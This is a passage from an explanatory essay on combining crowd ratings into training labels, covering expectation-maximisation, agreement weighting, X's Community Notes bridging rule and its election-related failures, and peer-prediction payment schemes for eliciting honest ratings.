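Starting from the majority vote implicitly makes the same assumption. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, argue that this starting point almost eliminates the risk of a reversed solution. They say a reversal would probably require more than half the labels to be wrong, and the data would then be uninformative anyway. The last point seems mistaken, since reversed ratings are still informative to someone who knows they are reversed.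 A few trusted labels would be enough to tell whether they are. If one of the two labellings is right 80% of the time, checking 11 random claims will identify it about 99% of the time.

Popular misconceptions are harder to detect. The assumption is about average accuracy over all claims, and the final check reverses either every label or none. A crowd that is right about most things but wrong about vaccines will pass, and EM will assign high confidence to the crowd's wrong labels about vaccines.

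### Closeness and classifiers

Agreement can produce weights without EM. Meir, Amir and colleagues, in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, measure how often each rater disagrees with the others on average, and give more weight to those who disagree less. They call the idea behind it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy families: good raters are all alike, while each bad rater is bad in their own way. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, a rater with error rate $f$ has an expected disagreement of

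$$\mu + (1 - 2\mu) f$$

where $\mu$ is the crowd's average error rate. If $\mu$ is 0.3, a rater who is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with others on 34% of claims, and one who guesses disagrees on 50%. If $\mu$ is one half, everyone has the same expected disagreement and the method learns nothing. Above one half, worse raters look better, which is the reversed crowd again.

The general version of the formula subtracts a term for errors that a rater shares with the crowd, so raters who make the popular mistake look more accurate than they are. Meir and colleagues give an example in which raters put three items in order, and nearly all of them reverse the same one of the three pairs. A rater who reverses a different pair is exactly as far from the crowd as one who reverses all three. Without assumptions about how errors are distributed, Meir and colleagues can only guarantee to separate raters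 with less than the average error from raters with more than three times the average.

Both approaches use only the ratings, not what the claims say. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) adds a classifier trained on the items, with the majority's verdicts as labels. The prediction for each item comes from a copy of the classifier trained without that item. The method then takes a weighted average of the classifier's prediction and the raters' verdicts. A rater's weight depends on how often they agree with other raters, and the classifier's weight depends on how often it agrees with the majority. The classifier matters most for items with only one or two ratings, where there is little agreement to measure.

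Goh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small photographs with labels mainly from less accurate raters. They used each method to pick the 100 labels most likely to be wrong. With their stronger classifier, CROWDLAB's picks were wrong about 21 times as often as labels chosen at random, compared with about 15 times for Dawid–Skene and 6 times for the plain share of raters who agreed. CROWDLAB also usually produced the most accurate labels. But the classifier alone did slightly better than CROWDLAB at picking those 100 labels. Giving every rater equal weight hardly changed the results, so on these photographs, how much to trust the classifier mattered far more than which raters to trust.

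A classifier trained on the crowd's labels can correct the crowd's mistakes. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Who Said What* with images of handwritten digits. A network trained on correct labels misread 1.0% of new digits. When the researchers replaced half the training labels with random wrong ones, the error rose only to 2.3%, and with 80% wrong labels it was 8.2%. Even then, the correct digit was the most common label for each shape, at 20%, while each wrong digit had about 9%. Random errors cancel out over many similar examples, but if the crowd always mistook sevens for ones, the classifier would learn to do the same. Treating a classifier as another rater also lets the model help choose its own training labels, a problem that a later section covers.

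### Does any method win consistently?

Wullschleger and colleagues compared about ten methods on six datasets with known answers. Some of the methods come from *item response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the raters take the place of students, and the methods have to make their estimates without seeing the correct answers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many of the items in each class a method finds with how often it is right when it assigns an item to that class (1 is perfect). "Agreement-weighted" is a vote that gives more weight to raters who agree with the consensus.

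| Dataset | Ratings per item | Majority | Agreement-weighted | Dawid–Skene | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking animals | 5 | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Music genres | 4 | 0.694 | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.915 | 0.918 |
| Whether one text implies another | 10 | 0.917 | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Small photographs, many ratings | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
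| Small photographs, few ratings | 3 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.915 |

An item response model came first on four datasets, usually by a tiny margin. Dawid–Skene clearly beat majority voting on the animals, where its error tables can capture which species raters confuse. It did slightly worse than majority voting on the photographs with three ratings each. With 51 ratings per photograph, the choice of method made no practical difference.

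Better labels also don't guarantee a better model. When Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers on the ratings, no method significantly improved both F1 and calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy) compared with training on majority labels.

In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) compared 13 ways of training classifiers on crowd ratings. Majority voting consistently ranked worst, which is stronger evidence against it than the table suggests. The other rankings depended on how the researchers chose training settings such as the learning rate. On one set of news articles, the method that ranked first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning, and the ninth rose to first. The 35 datasets were variants of only five collections. In some variants, the researchers deliberately kept the worst ratings for each item, which may have made majority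 voting perform worse than it usually would.

A developer with several independent ratings per item can thus expect these methods to add between zero and about ten points, and no method is reliably the best. But the tests mostly involve songs, photographs and short texts, where raters have little reason to copy each other, and neither benchmark measures how the methods perform when raters do copy.

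### Three copiers and two independent raters

Suppose three raters copy their verdicts from one source that is right 60% of the time. Two other raters judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. The copiers needn't be dishonest, since three people who trust the same newspaper would behave like this. (Deliberate collusion comes later.)

The three copiers always form the majority, so they agree with it 100% of the time. An independent rater agrees with the source when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

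| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Average agreement with the other four raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copier | 60% | 100% | 78% |
| Each independent rater | 80% | 56% | 59% |

Both measures of agreement rank the worse raters first. If we weight votes by agreement with the majority, the copiers have a total weight of 3, against 1.12 for the independent raters. If we weight them by the average agreement in the last column, the totals are 2.34 and 1.18. The copiers win every vote either way, and the crowd label stays 60% accurate.

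EM does no better. Starting from the majority, it estimates that the copiers are right 100% of the time and stays there. The problem is the model, which assumes that raters err independently. Whatever the starting point, 100% accuracy for the copiers fits the ratings much better under that assumption than the true accuracies do, because three independent raters with 60% accuracy would rarely agree on everything. The ratings are about 3.5 times as probable per claim under the wrong explanation, which typically becomes a factor of more than 200,000 over ten claims. Collecting more ratings therefore only widens the gap in favor of the wrong raters.

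### What can correct it

The first remedy is to model the copying. If we knew that the three copiers were repeating one source, we could count them as a single rater. That leaves three independent raters, which is just enough to recover their accuracies from agreement alone. If raters $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of claims, independence implies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

The source agrees with each independent rater 56% of the time, and the independent raters agree with each other 68% of the time. If all three are better than chance, these rates are only possible if the source is right 60% of the time and each independent rater is right 80% of the time. The best voting rule follows the independent raters when they agree and the source when they don't. It is right 83% of the time, 23 percentage points more than a vote that doesn't account for the copying.

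We can tell from the ratings that some raters' errors are correlated, but not whose. If the three copiers were always right and everyone's errors were independent, the other two raters would agree with each other about 51% of the time. They actually agree 68% of the time, so the independence assumption is wrong. But the three could still be experts who are always right, if the other two are right only 56% of the time and tend to make the same mistakes. This explanation predicts every combination of ratings exactly as often as the copying explanation does, so we need other information to choose between them.

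Such information might include when people rated, which links they opened, or whether they gave identical reasons. A developer could also assume that perfect agreement is suspicious, which seems sensible for contested claims but foolish for easy ones. Partial copying is even harder to handle, because the model needs extra parameters to describe which raters share errors and how strongly. Wullschleger and colleagues mention an existing method that uses correlations between raters, but did not test it.

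The second remedy is to score the raters against trusted labels. On 100 such labels, the copiers would score about 60% and the independent raters about 80%, give or take four or five points, and that gap is usually large enough to tell them apart. The Nitzan–Paroush weights would then be about 0.41 for each copier and 1.39 for each independent rater, so the two independent raters together would outweigh the three copiers by 2.77 to 1.22. The resulting label would be 83% accurate, even though nobody has modelled the copying.

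This works only because there are just three copiers. Seven copiers would have a combined weight of 2.84 and would win every vote again, even with every rater's accuracy measured correctly. The developer therefore has to use the trusted labels to check whether raters make the same mistakes together. This takes few labels when the copying is exact, because seven copiers are all wrong on 40% of claims, while seven independent raters with 60% accuracy would all be wrong on the same claim only about once in 600 claims.

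Experts have to spend time producing trusted labels, and the claims they label have to resemble those the crowd will judge. A rater who does well on test questions about geography may still repeat one newspaper's errors about vaccines. Raters also must not know which claims are tests, or they may judge those more carefully than the rest.

A developer can also learn all the raters' weights jointly. Guan and colleagues did this with 31 doctors who graded photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. They trained a network to imitate each doctor, then learned how much weight to give each imitation. A doctor who was about as accurate as the others but made different errors tended to get more weight. However, the training target was the average opinion of the doctors who had graded each photograph, so joint weighting could not remove a mistake that most of them shared. That would require trusted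 labels as the target.

A classifier like CROWDLAB's could help with the copiers if their source made its mistakes at random, because random mistakes cancel out over many similar claims. It would not help much if the source had a consistent slant, because the classifier would learn the slant too.

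## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Political loyalty can cause the same problem as copying. If 90 of 100 raters support one party and judge every political claim by party loyalty, they will nearly always agree with each other. Expectation-maximisation would estimate that the 90 are accurate and the other ten are very inaccurate. A *bridging rule* is an aggregation rule that requires support from raters who usually disagree with one another, so the larger side can't decide the label by itself. X's Community Notes uses the best-known example.

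Twitter (now X) began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers wrote and rated the notes. At first, a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters, which a large enough group of like-minded users could supply. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the bridging rule that replaced this vote in *Birdwatch*. They all worked at Twitter, so their evaluation of the rule was not independent.

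### How the rule scores a note

The rule predicts the rating that each user $u$ would give each note $n$. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The prediction is

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, and the note's slant, $f_n$, are each a single number that can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's *intercept*, which measures how helpful people find the note beyond what the other terms explain.

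The program uses only the ratings, with no information about who is on the left or the right. It looks for the numbers that reproduce those ratings most closely, so people who like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers.

For a rater of average leniency, a note's predicted rating changes linearly with the rater's viewpoint, with slope $f_n$. At a viewpoint of zero, midway between the sides, the predicted rating is $\mu + i_n$. Since $\mu$ is the same for every note, ranking notes by $i_n$ ranks them by the predicted rating from someone in the middle. In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept $i_n$ of at least 0.40 counted as helpful and appeared under the post. A note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings.

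Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. All 90 rate note A helpful, and none of the ten do. In each group, 70% rate note B helpful. The following results exclude differences in leniency and the penalties described below.

| | Larger side | Smaller side | Raw vote | Fitted value midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Note B | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 70% |

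For note A, the line passes through 1 at a viewpoint of +1 and through 0 at −1, so its height at a viewpoint of 0 is 0.5. For note B, the line is flat at 0.7. The bridging rule therefore ranks B first, whereas a raw vote ranks A first. If $\mu$ is 0.2, subtracting it gives intercepts of 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so only B passes the threshold.

The two sides don't have to support a note equally. With $\mu$ at 0.2, a note passes if the two sides' shares of support average at least 60%, so a note with unanimous support on one side needs only 20% on the other. If fewer than 20% of the other side support it, the note fails however many people on the first side rate it. In this simplified version, a sufficiently united side can therefore block a note even if it is much smaller than the other side.

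The penalties matter most when only one side has rated a note. The program looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

$$E + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

Here $E$ is the squared prediction error summed over all ratings, and the other two terms penalize large values. Twitter chose weights of 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for viewpoints and slants, so an intercept is penalized five times as heavily as a viewpoint or slant of the same size.

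Suppose only the 90 raters on the larger side had seen note A. With $\mu$ still at 0.2, their ratings would determine only the sum of $i_n$ and $f_n$, which would be 0.8. If both terms were penalized equally, the split with the smallest total penalty would be 0.40 each, and the note would reach the threshold with ratings from one side alone. With the actual penalties, that split is about 0.13 for the intercept and 0.67 for the slant, so the program attributes most of the note's popularity to the raters' politics. Wojcik and colleagues chose these penalties because they considered it worse to display a bad note than to miss a good one.

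The 2022 version ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, and contributors whose own notes had done badly. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. In effect, each rater got a weight of one or zero based on agreement with the crowd, so someone who was right when most people were wrong could be excluded. To make it harder for raters to pass by copying a note's label, the program measured agreement using only ratings made before the note received its label.

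The basic formula still accounts for most of what X displays. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) fitted it to X's public data up to March 2025, including about 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. When one displayed note and one undisplayed note were picked at random, the displayed note had the higher intercept 92% of the time.

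A bridging rule deals with correlated errors only if they follow the main division between raters. For most people, believing that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has nothing to do with political party, so raters on both sides could rate a note repeating the myth as helpful, giving it a high intercept. The ratings also measure helpfulness rather than truth.

### The notes that X displays

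X displays few of the notes that people propose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes written to flag a post as misleading, 11.97% reached helpful status, 2.81% were rejected as not helpful, and the other 85.22% never received either status.

Most of the evidence suggests that displayed notes are accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research that found high agreement between displayed notes and professional fact-checkers, and other work that found credible sources in notes about COVID-19 vaccines. But X displays a note only when people on both sides like it, and such notes probably concern easier questions than the rest. We can therefore infer little from their accuracy about how reliable the crowd would be on claims where the sides disagree.

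Notes also seem to change what readers believe. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users about posts that contributors had marked as potentially misleading, and showed the notes to a random group of them. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey had found a larger effect, 41%, compared with 22% for notes selected by the old supermajority vote. But the team had used that survey to choose the algorithm, which probably inflated the 41% figure. The April survey also included notes that scored too low to be displayed, which may explain some of the drop. These figures measure only how well notes persuade readers, which false notes can also do.

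The largest measured effect is on sharing. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied 237,677 posts on which contributors had written notes. They matched posts whose notes appeared with similar posts whose notes never did, and compared how reposting changed. After a note appeared, reposts were on average 62% lower than expected from the matched posts. The reduction grew from about 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth.

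The comparison is more convincing because the two groups followed similar trends before the notes appeared, but it can't rule out every other explanation. If a news outlet debunks a post, raters may agree on a note at about the same time as readers stop sharing the post, and the method would attribute the drop in sharing to the note.

Most notes also arrive late. In this study, the median delay between a post and its displayed note was 18.1 hours, while an average post with a note got half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within 6.25 hours. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the median delay was 15 hours and 17 minutes by early 2025. Half of the displayed notes had appeared within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being submitted, so more of the delay seems to have come from waiting for somebody to write the note than from waiting for ratings.

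This delay makes the overall effect much smaller. In what appears to be the published version of the study, in *Nature Communications*, notes reduced later spread by 61.2% but total engagement by only an estimated 14.9%, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). A separate analysis by the same team found no effect on engagement with misinformation, according to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) adds that notes can draw attention to misleading posts and bring their authors likes and followers. It seems fairly safe to say that people share a post less once it has a note, but the evidence that the programme greatly reduces the spread of falsehoods is much weaker.

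### The notes that stay hidden

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the scores with separate estimates of users' politics, based on which members of parliament they followed. In all 13 countries they examined, the division the program learned from the ratings closely matched the country's main political division. In the United States this was left against right, while in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions. The program therefore finds the division it is supposed to find, but because the rule requires agreement across that division, it has the most trouble labelling the topics a country disagrees about most.

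The notes about four national elections show this. The table gives the share that reached helpful status between a month before each vote and a week after it.

| Election | Notes about the election | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the share was 39%. Few people feel a political loyalty to a fake cryptocurrency giveaway.

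Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe this as systematic under-moderation, but the percentages alone don't establish that, because they didn't check whether the notes were accurate. Election notes might be worse, perhaps because people write more opinions and fewer corrections in the weeks before a vote. To know whether the rule hides good notes, we need notes that somebody has checked for accuracy.

In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US elections. X did not display accurate notes on 209 of them (74%), Fortune (2024) reported. A case from Los Angeles in June 2026 shows how this can happen.

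After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that none went to Spencer Pratt, the prominent conservative candidate. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to a delay in the Associated Press's automated results feed. The feed added votes for one group of candidates, then sixty seconds later for a second group that included Pratt, and somebody took a screenshot between the two updates. Across both updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. Poynter also attributed the claim to a lag in the feed, and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles called it false.

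DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, with links to sources such as the county's official results, and eight argued that it was true. By 10 June, X had displayed none of the 60 notes.

An analysis tool that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings classified nearly all of these notes as having no consensus, so a lack of ratings doesn't explain this. DiResta concludes that a party-line split can work as a veto on a basic fact-check. The same is true in the worked example, where a note fails if almost everyone on one side rejects it, whatever the evidence.

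Ratings don't record people's motives, and some raters may have found a note badly written or unnecessary. That could easily cause one note to fail, but it doesn't convincingly explain why about fifty failed, by different authors, on a claim that anyone could check against the county's website. But this is a single case that attracted attention because the system failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

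NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published a broader count in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts that spread false claims about the US midterm elections. Thirteen of them, or 6.9%, carried a note the next day, and one of the posts without a note had been up since March.

The 93.1% figure is a share of posts, although The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes NewsGuard as saying that X failed to flag 93.1% of false claims. The tracker covered only 27 claims. NewsGuard matched the posts to its own database of falsehoods, so they are not a random sample of false election posts. The press reports don't report how many of the 176 posts without a displayed note had proposed notes. Raters may have disagreed about notes on some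 of these posts, as they did in Los Angeles, and perhaps nobody wrote notes for others.

Deleted posts could also distort the count, because people often delete a post after a note appears. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 33.4% of posts with a displayed note had disappeared by the time of collection, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes were never displayed. Applying those rates to NewsGuard's sample raises the share with notes from 6.9% to about 8.6%. This correction is crude, but it suggests that deletions don't explain much of the result.

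### Is trust worth the missing notes?

The argument for the rule is that people on both sides can trust the notes they do see. This is a serious argument in the United States, where about 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers favour one side, according to a survey cited by Wojcik and colleagues. A correction does little good if the people who believe the falsehood dismiss its source. If X displayed notes that only one side accepted, the other side might ignore all notes, including those about scams. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, made a similar defence in Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*, attributing the notes' effectiveness to their quality.

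There is some evidence that requiring agreement makes people trust notes more. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes an experiment in which people across the political spectrum found notes more trustworthy than plain warnings such as "Checked by fact-checkers". But the notes, unlike the warnings, explained what was wrong with a post, so people may have liked the explanation and cared very little about who had approved it. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* makes a similar criticism, that the study did not compare notes with explanations by professionals.

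The comparison with supermajority voting is better evidence, because both methods chose among notes. Republicans rated the notes chosen by the bridging rule about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by supermajority voting, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. These results favor the bridging rule, but they come from the same survey that the team used to choose the algorithm. None of these studies tested the central prediction that displaying accurate but disputed notes would damage trust in other notes.

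Because the argument for trust is about what to display, it gives a platform a reason to show no note on the Los Angeles claim, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to treat the 51 correct notes as bad. DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also point to combining the two. Combining them would make even more sense for training data, because a developer can use a fact-checker's verdict without displaying it to anyone.

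### Reading a missing label

The simplest way to turn Community Notes into training data is to label displayed notes as good and all others as bad. By Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures, raters never reached a verdict on about 97% of the notes that this method would label bad.

A note may lack a positive label because it is false, because it is true but irrelevant or rude, because raters dispute it, or because too few people have rated it. Only 16.9% of all notes received fewer than five ratings, so most undecided notes had at least five, though perhaps mainly from one side. In the public data, 27% of notes don't call the post misleading. Most of these argue that no note is needed, and X never displays them, whatever their ratings.

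We can infer even less from the absence of a note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that contributors had proposed notes for only 12.5% of the posts on which users had requested one. Treating the rest as accurate would label thousands of posts "true" only because there were too few volunteers to write notes.

Developers can recover some of the missing information, since X publishes the individual ratings. A low intercept with little slant suggests that both sides rejected the note. A large slant suggests a dispute, and a small number of ratings suggests waiting for more. Keeping these cases as separate labels, or training on the intercept and slant directly, would be better than reducing them all to "not displayed". The labels can still change, because raters sometimes revise their verdicts after a note appears.

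Developers could instead drop every undecided note, but this removes contested subjects much more often than easy ones. The resulting dataset would have many notes about scams and relatively few about elections, so good results on it would be weak evidence of how well the model handles political claims. Neither approach helps with the Los Angeles notes. Labelling by display gives the 51 correct notes and the eight false ones the same label, and dropping undecided notes removes nearly all of the correct ones. A developer could tell from the slant that people disagreed about these notes, but would need trusted labels to learn which side was right, which in this case meant looking up the county's results.

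## Rewarding raters for honesty when nobody knows the answer

All the methods so far assume that raters report what they think. But if a system pays raters or weights their votes based on agreement, some of them have a reason to lie.

Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to orbit the Sun. Suppose a rater knows this but expects 80% of other raters to call the statement false. If the rater earns a dollar for matching one other rater, chosen at random, then reporting "false" earns 80 cents on average and reporting "true" earns 20 cents. If the dollar depends on matching the majority of eleven others who judge independently, "false" earns about 99 cents on average and "true" about 1 cent. If everyone who knows about Venus reasons this way, every rating will be wrong, and the ratings won't show that a fifth of the raters knew the correct answer.

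Weights can have the same effect on people who want their ratings to count. The 2022 filter in Community Notes dropped raters who disagreed with the provisional labels too often. It prevented raters from copying a label, but they could still guess it.

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which programs called evaluators score language models' answers from 0 to 10. An evaluator earns less the further its score is from the consensus. Its weight rises if the gap is under five points and falls if the gap is larger. If an evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 9 but the consensus is 4, scoring it 9 earns half of the maximum agreement reward and scoring it 4 earns all of it. The team, at DGrid AI, designed the weights to limit malicious evaluators, but the weights can also reduce the influence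 of an honest evaluator who is right when the others are wrong.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed *peer prediction*, a payment method that can make honesty worthwhile even for a rater in the minority. It has three steps.

1. The rater reports a verdict, such as "true".
2. The system uses that verdict to forecast what another rater, the *reference rater*, will report.
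3. The system pays the rater according to how good the forecast was. One option is to pay the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the reference rater's actual report.

The logarithm is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Suppose the system knows that people who think the Venus claim is true expect 80% of others to call it false, while people who think it is false expect 90% to do so. A rater who thinks the claim is true then has these expected payments.

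| Report | Payment for matching one rater | Peer prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (honest) | 0.20 | 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 |
| "False" | 0.80 | 0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1 = −0.54 |

Honesty now pays slightly more, because a report of "false" makes the system forecast 90%, while the rater believes the right figure is 80%. The scores are negative, but the system can add a constant to every payment without changing the incentive, and can multiply the payments to cover the effort of checking a claim. Miller and colleagues give a similar example, in which a buyer has a bad experience with a product but still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. Paying for agreement would lead this buyer to report a good experience, while peer prediction gives an expected score of −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying.

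The system has to know how raters' opinions correlate, and the raters have to hold the same beliefs about this as the system. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the correlations from past ratings, which is reasonable for restaurants but harder for a claim unlike any earlier one. A rater who has heard a popular podcast repeat a myth knows more than the system about what others will say, and may gain by misreporting if that makes the system's forecast of their answers more accurate.

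Even with perfect knowledge, honesty is only one of the possible *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which no rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Suppose everyone calls every claim false without reading it. The reference rater always says "false", so the best report is also "false", which scores ln 0.9, or −0.11. Honest raters in this example would average about −0.34, so calling everything false scores higher than honesty and takes no work. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that this problem is unavoidable when two raters answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their answers.

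Miller and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to fund each rater's payment from the other raters so that they can't all make more money by colluding. However, equally skilled honest raters also break even on average, so if they all skip the reading, they lose no pay on average and save the effort.

### Comparing agreement across claims

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to score raters without knowing in advance how their opinions are correlated. A system can compare their reports on several claims, or it can ask them what they expect others to say.

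Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, took the approach of comparing claims. In the simplest version of their rule, two raters both judge claim $a$, while only the first judges claim $b$ and only the second judges claim $c$. If $x_1^a$ is the first rater's verdict on claim $a$, and so on, the payment for claim $a$ is

$$\mathbb{I}[x_1^a = x_2^a] - \mathbb{I}[x_1^b = x_2^c]$$

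The raters earn 1 if they agree about the same claim and lose 1 if their verdicts on two different claims match. Raters who always say "false" get 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who toss coins also average zero, because they agree about the same claim no more often than their verdicts on different claims match. If half of all claims are true and each rater is independently right 80% of the time, honest raters agree about the same claim 68% of the time and match on different claims 50% of the time, so they earn 0.18 on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other equilibrium pays more than honest effort. But the reward shrinks when most claims have the same answer. If 95% of claims are false, the same honest raters earn only about 0.03 on average.

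With more than two possible answers, raters can sometimes earn more under the rule by treating similar answers as the same. On a five-point scale, when one rater thinks an essay deserves a 1, another is more likely than usual to think it deserves a 2, so both can earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other. The condition that makes honesty the best strategy held for only about a third of the questions with three options, and for none with more. Their alternative, the *correlated agreement* rule, also rewards pairs of different answers that occur together more often than chance. Under this rule, no strategy earns more than honesty, and answering without looking always earns less.

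These guarantees assume that raters know nothing beforehand that distinguishes one claim from another, which is false for well-known misconceptions. Suppose raters say "false" about half of all claims, but about 80% of them say it about Venus. Each report counts once towards a bonus and once towards a penalty. Calling the Venus claim false earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, while calling it true earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so a rater who knows the claim is true again earns more by lying.

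Raters can also agree by relying on a clue that takes little effort to check. If half of all posts come from verified accounts and two raters call exactly those posts true, they always agree about the same post, and their answers on two different posts match half the time. They earn 0.5, nearly three times as much as the honest raters above. Shnayder and colleagues discuss this objection and the proposed remedy of checking a random sample of reports against ground truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that such checks waste too much effort at the scale needed. But they also prove that if every claim has even a small chance of getting a trusted rater, who is honest and right more than half the time, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

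It is unclear how often real people find the empty strategies. Shnayder and colleagues cite one experiment with compelling evidence that people do find them, and another where the strategies didn't seem to be a problem. The second experiment offered many possible answers, which made it harder for raters to settle on the same one.

### Asking what other people will say

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asked raters for their own answer and a prediction of what share of people would give each answer. The *Bayesian truth serum* gives high scores to answers that are more common than the crowd predicted. An answer's score is $\ln(x/y)$, where $x$ is the share of people who gave it and $y$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Raters earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

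In the Venus example, the rater who thinks the claim is true expects 20% of people to agree, and knows that those who think it is false predict only 10%. The average prediction would be about 11.5%. If 20% do say "true", that answer scores about 0.55, and "false" scores about −0.09. The honest answer scores higher because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do.

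Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the guarantee needs a very large number of raters for each question. A later version works for small groups, but gives its highest reward when everyone blindly reports the same thing. Shnayder and colleagues prefer not to ask for predictions, because collecting them is cumbersome and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to choose a label. Its *surprisingly popular* rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. A well-known example from the paper is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much more famous.

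Suppose 65% of people say yes and predict that 80% will agree with them. The other 35% say no, but they know that the mistake is common and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is then 76.5% for "yes" and 23.5% for "no". The actual share for "no" is 35%, more than predicted, so the rule picks "no", the correct answer, even though nearly two thirds of the crowd got it wrong.

This works whenever more people say "no" when "no" is correct than when "yes" is correct, and everyone knows both percentages. People who aren't sure which answer is correct will predict something between the two percentages, so the correct answer will get a larger share of the votes than people predict on average, even if only a minority gives it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, and reported about a fifth fewer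 errors than majority voting.

The rule can fail when people misjudge what others think, as they easily might about politics. Say 60 of 100 raters accept a false claim about an election and predict that 70% will call it true. The other 40 reject it and also assume that most people agree with them, so they predict that only 40% will call it true. The average prediction is 58%, and the actual share is higher, at 60%, so the rule picks "true".

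It is also easy to manipulate. In the Pennsylvania example, 15 of the people who said yes could reverse the result without changing their votes, by predicting that nobody would agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" would fall to 64.5%, just below the actual 65%. Paying for accurate predictions would discourage this only among people who care more about the payment than the result.

### Peer prediction between language models

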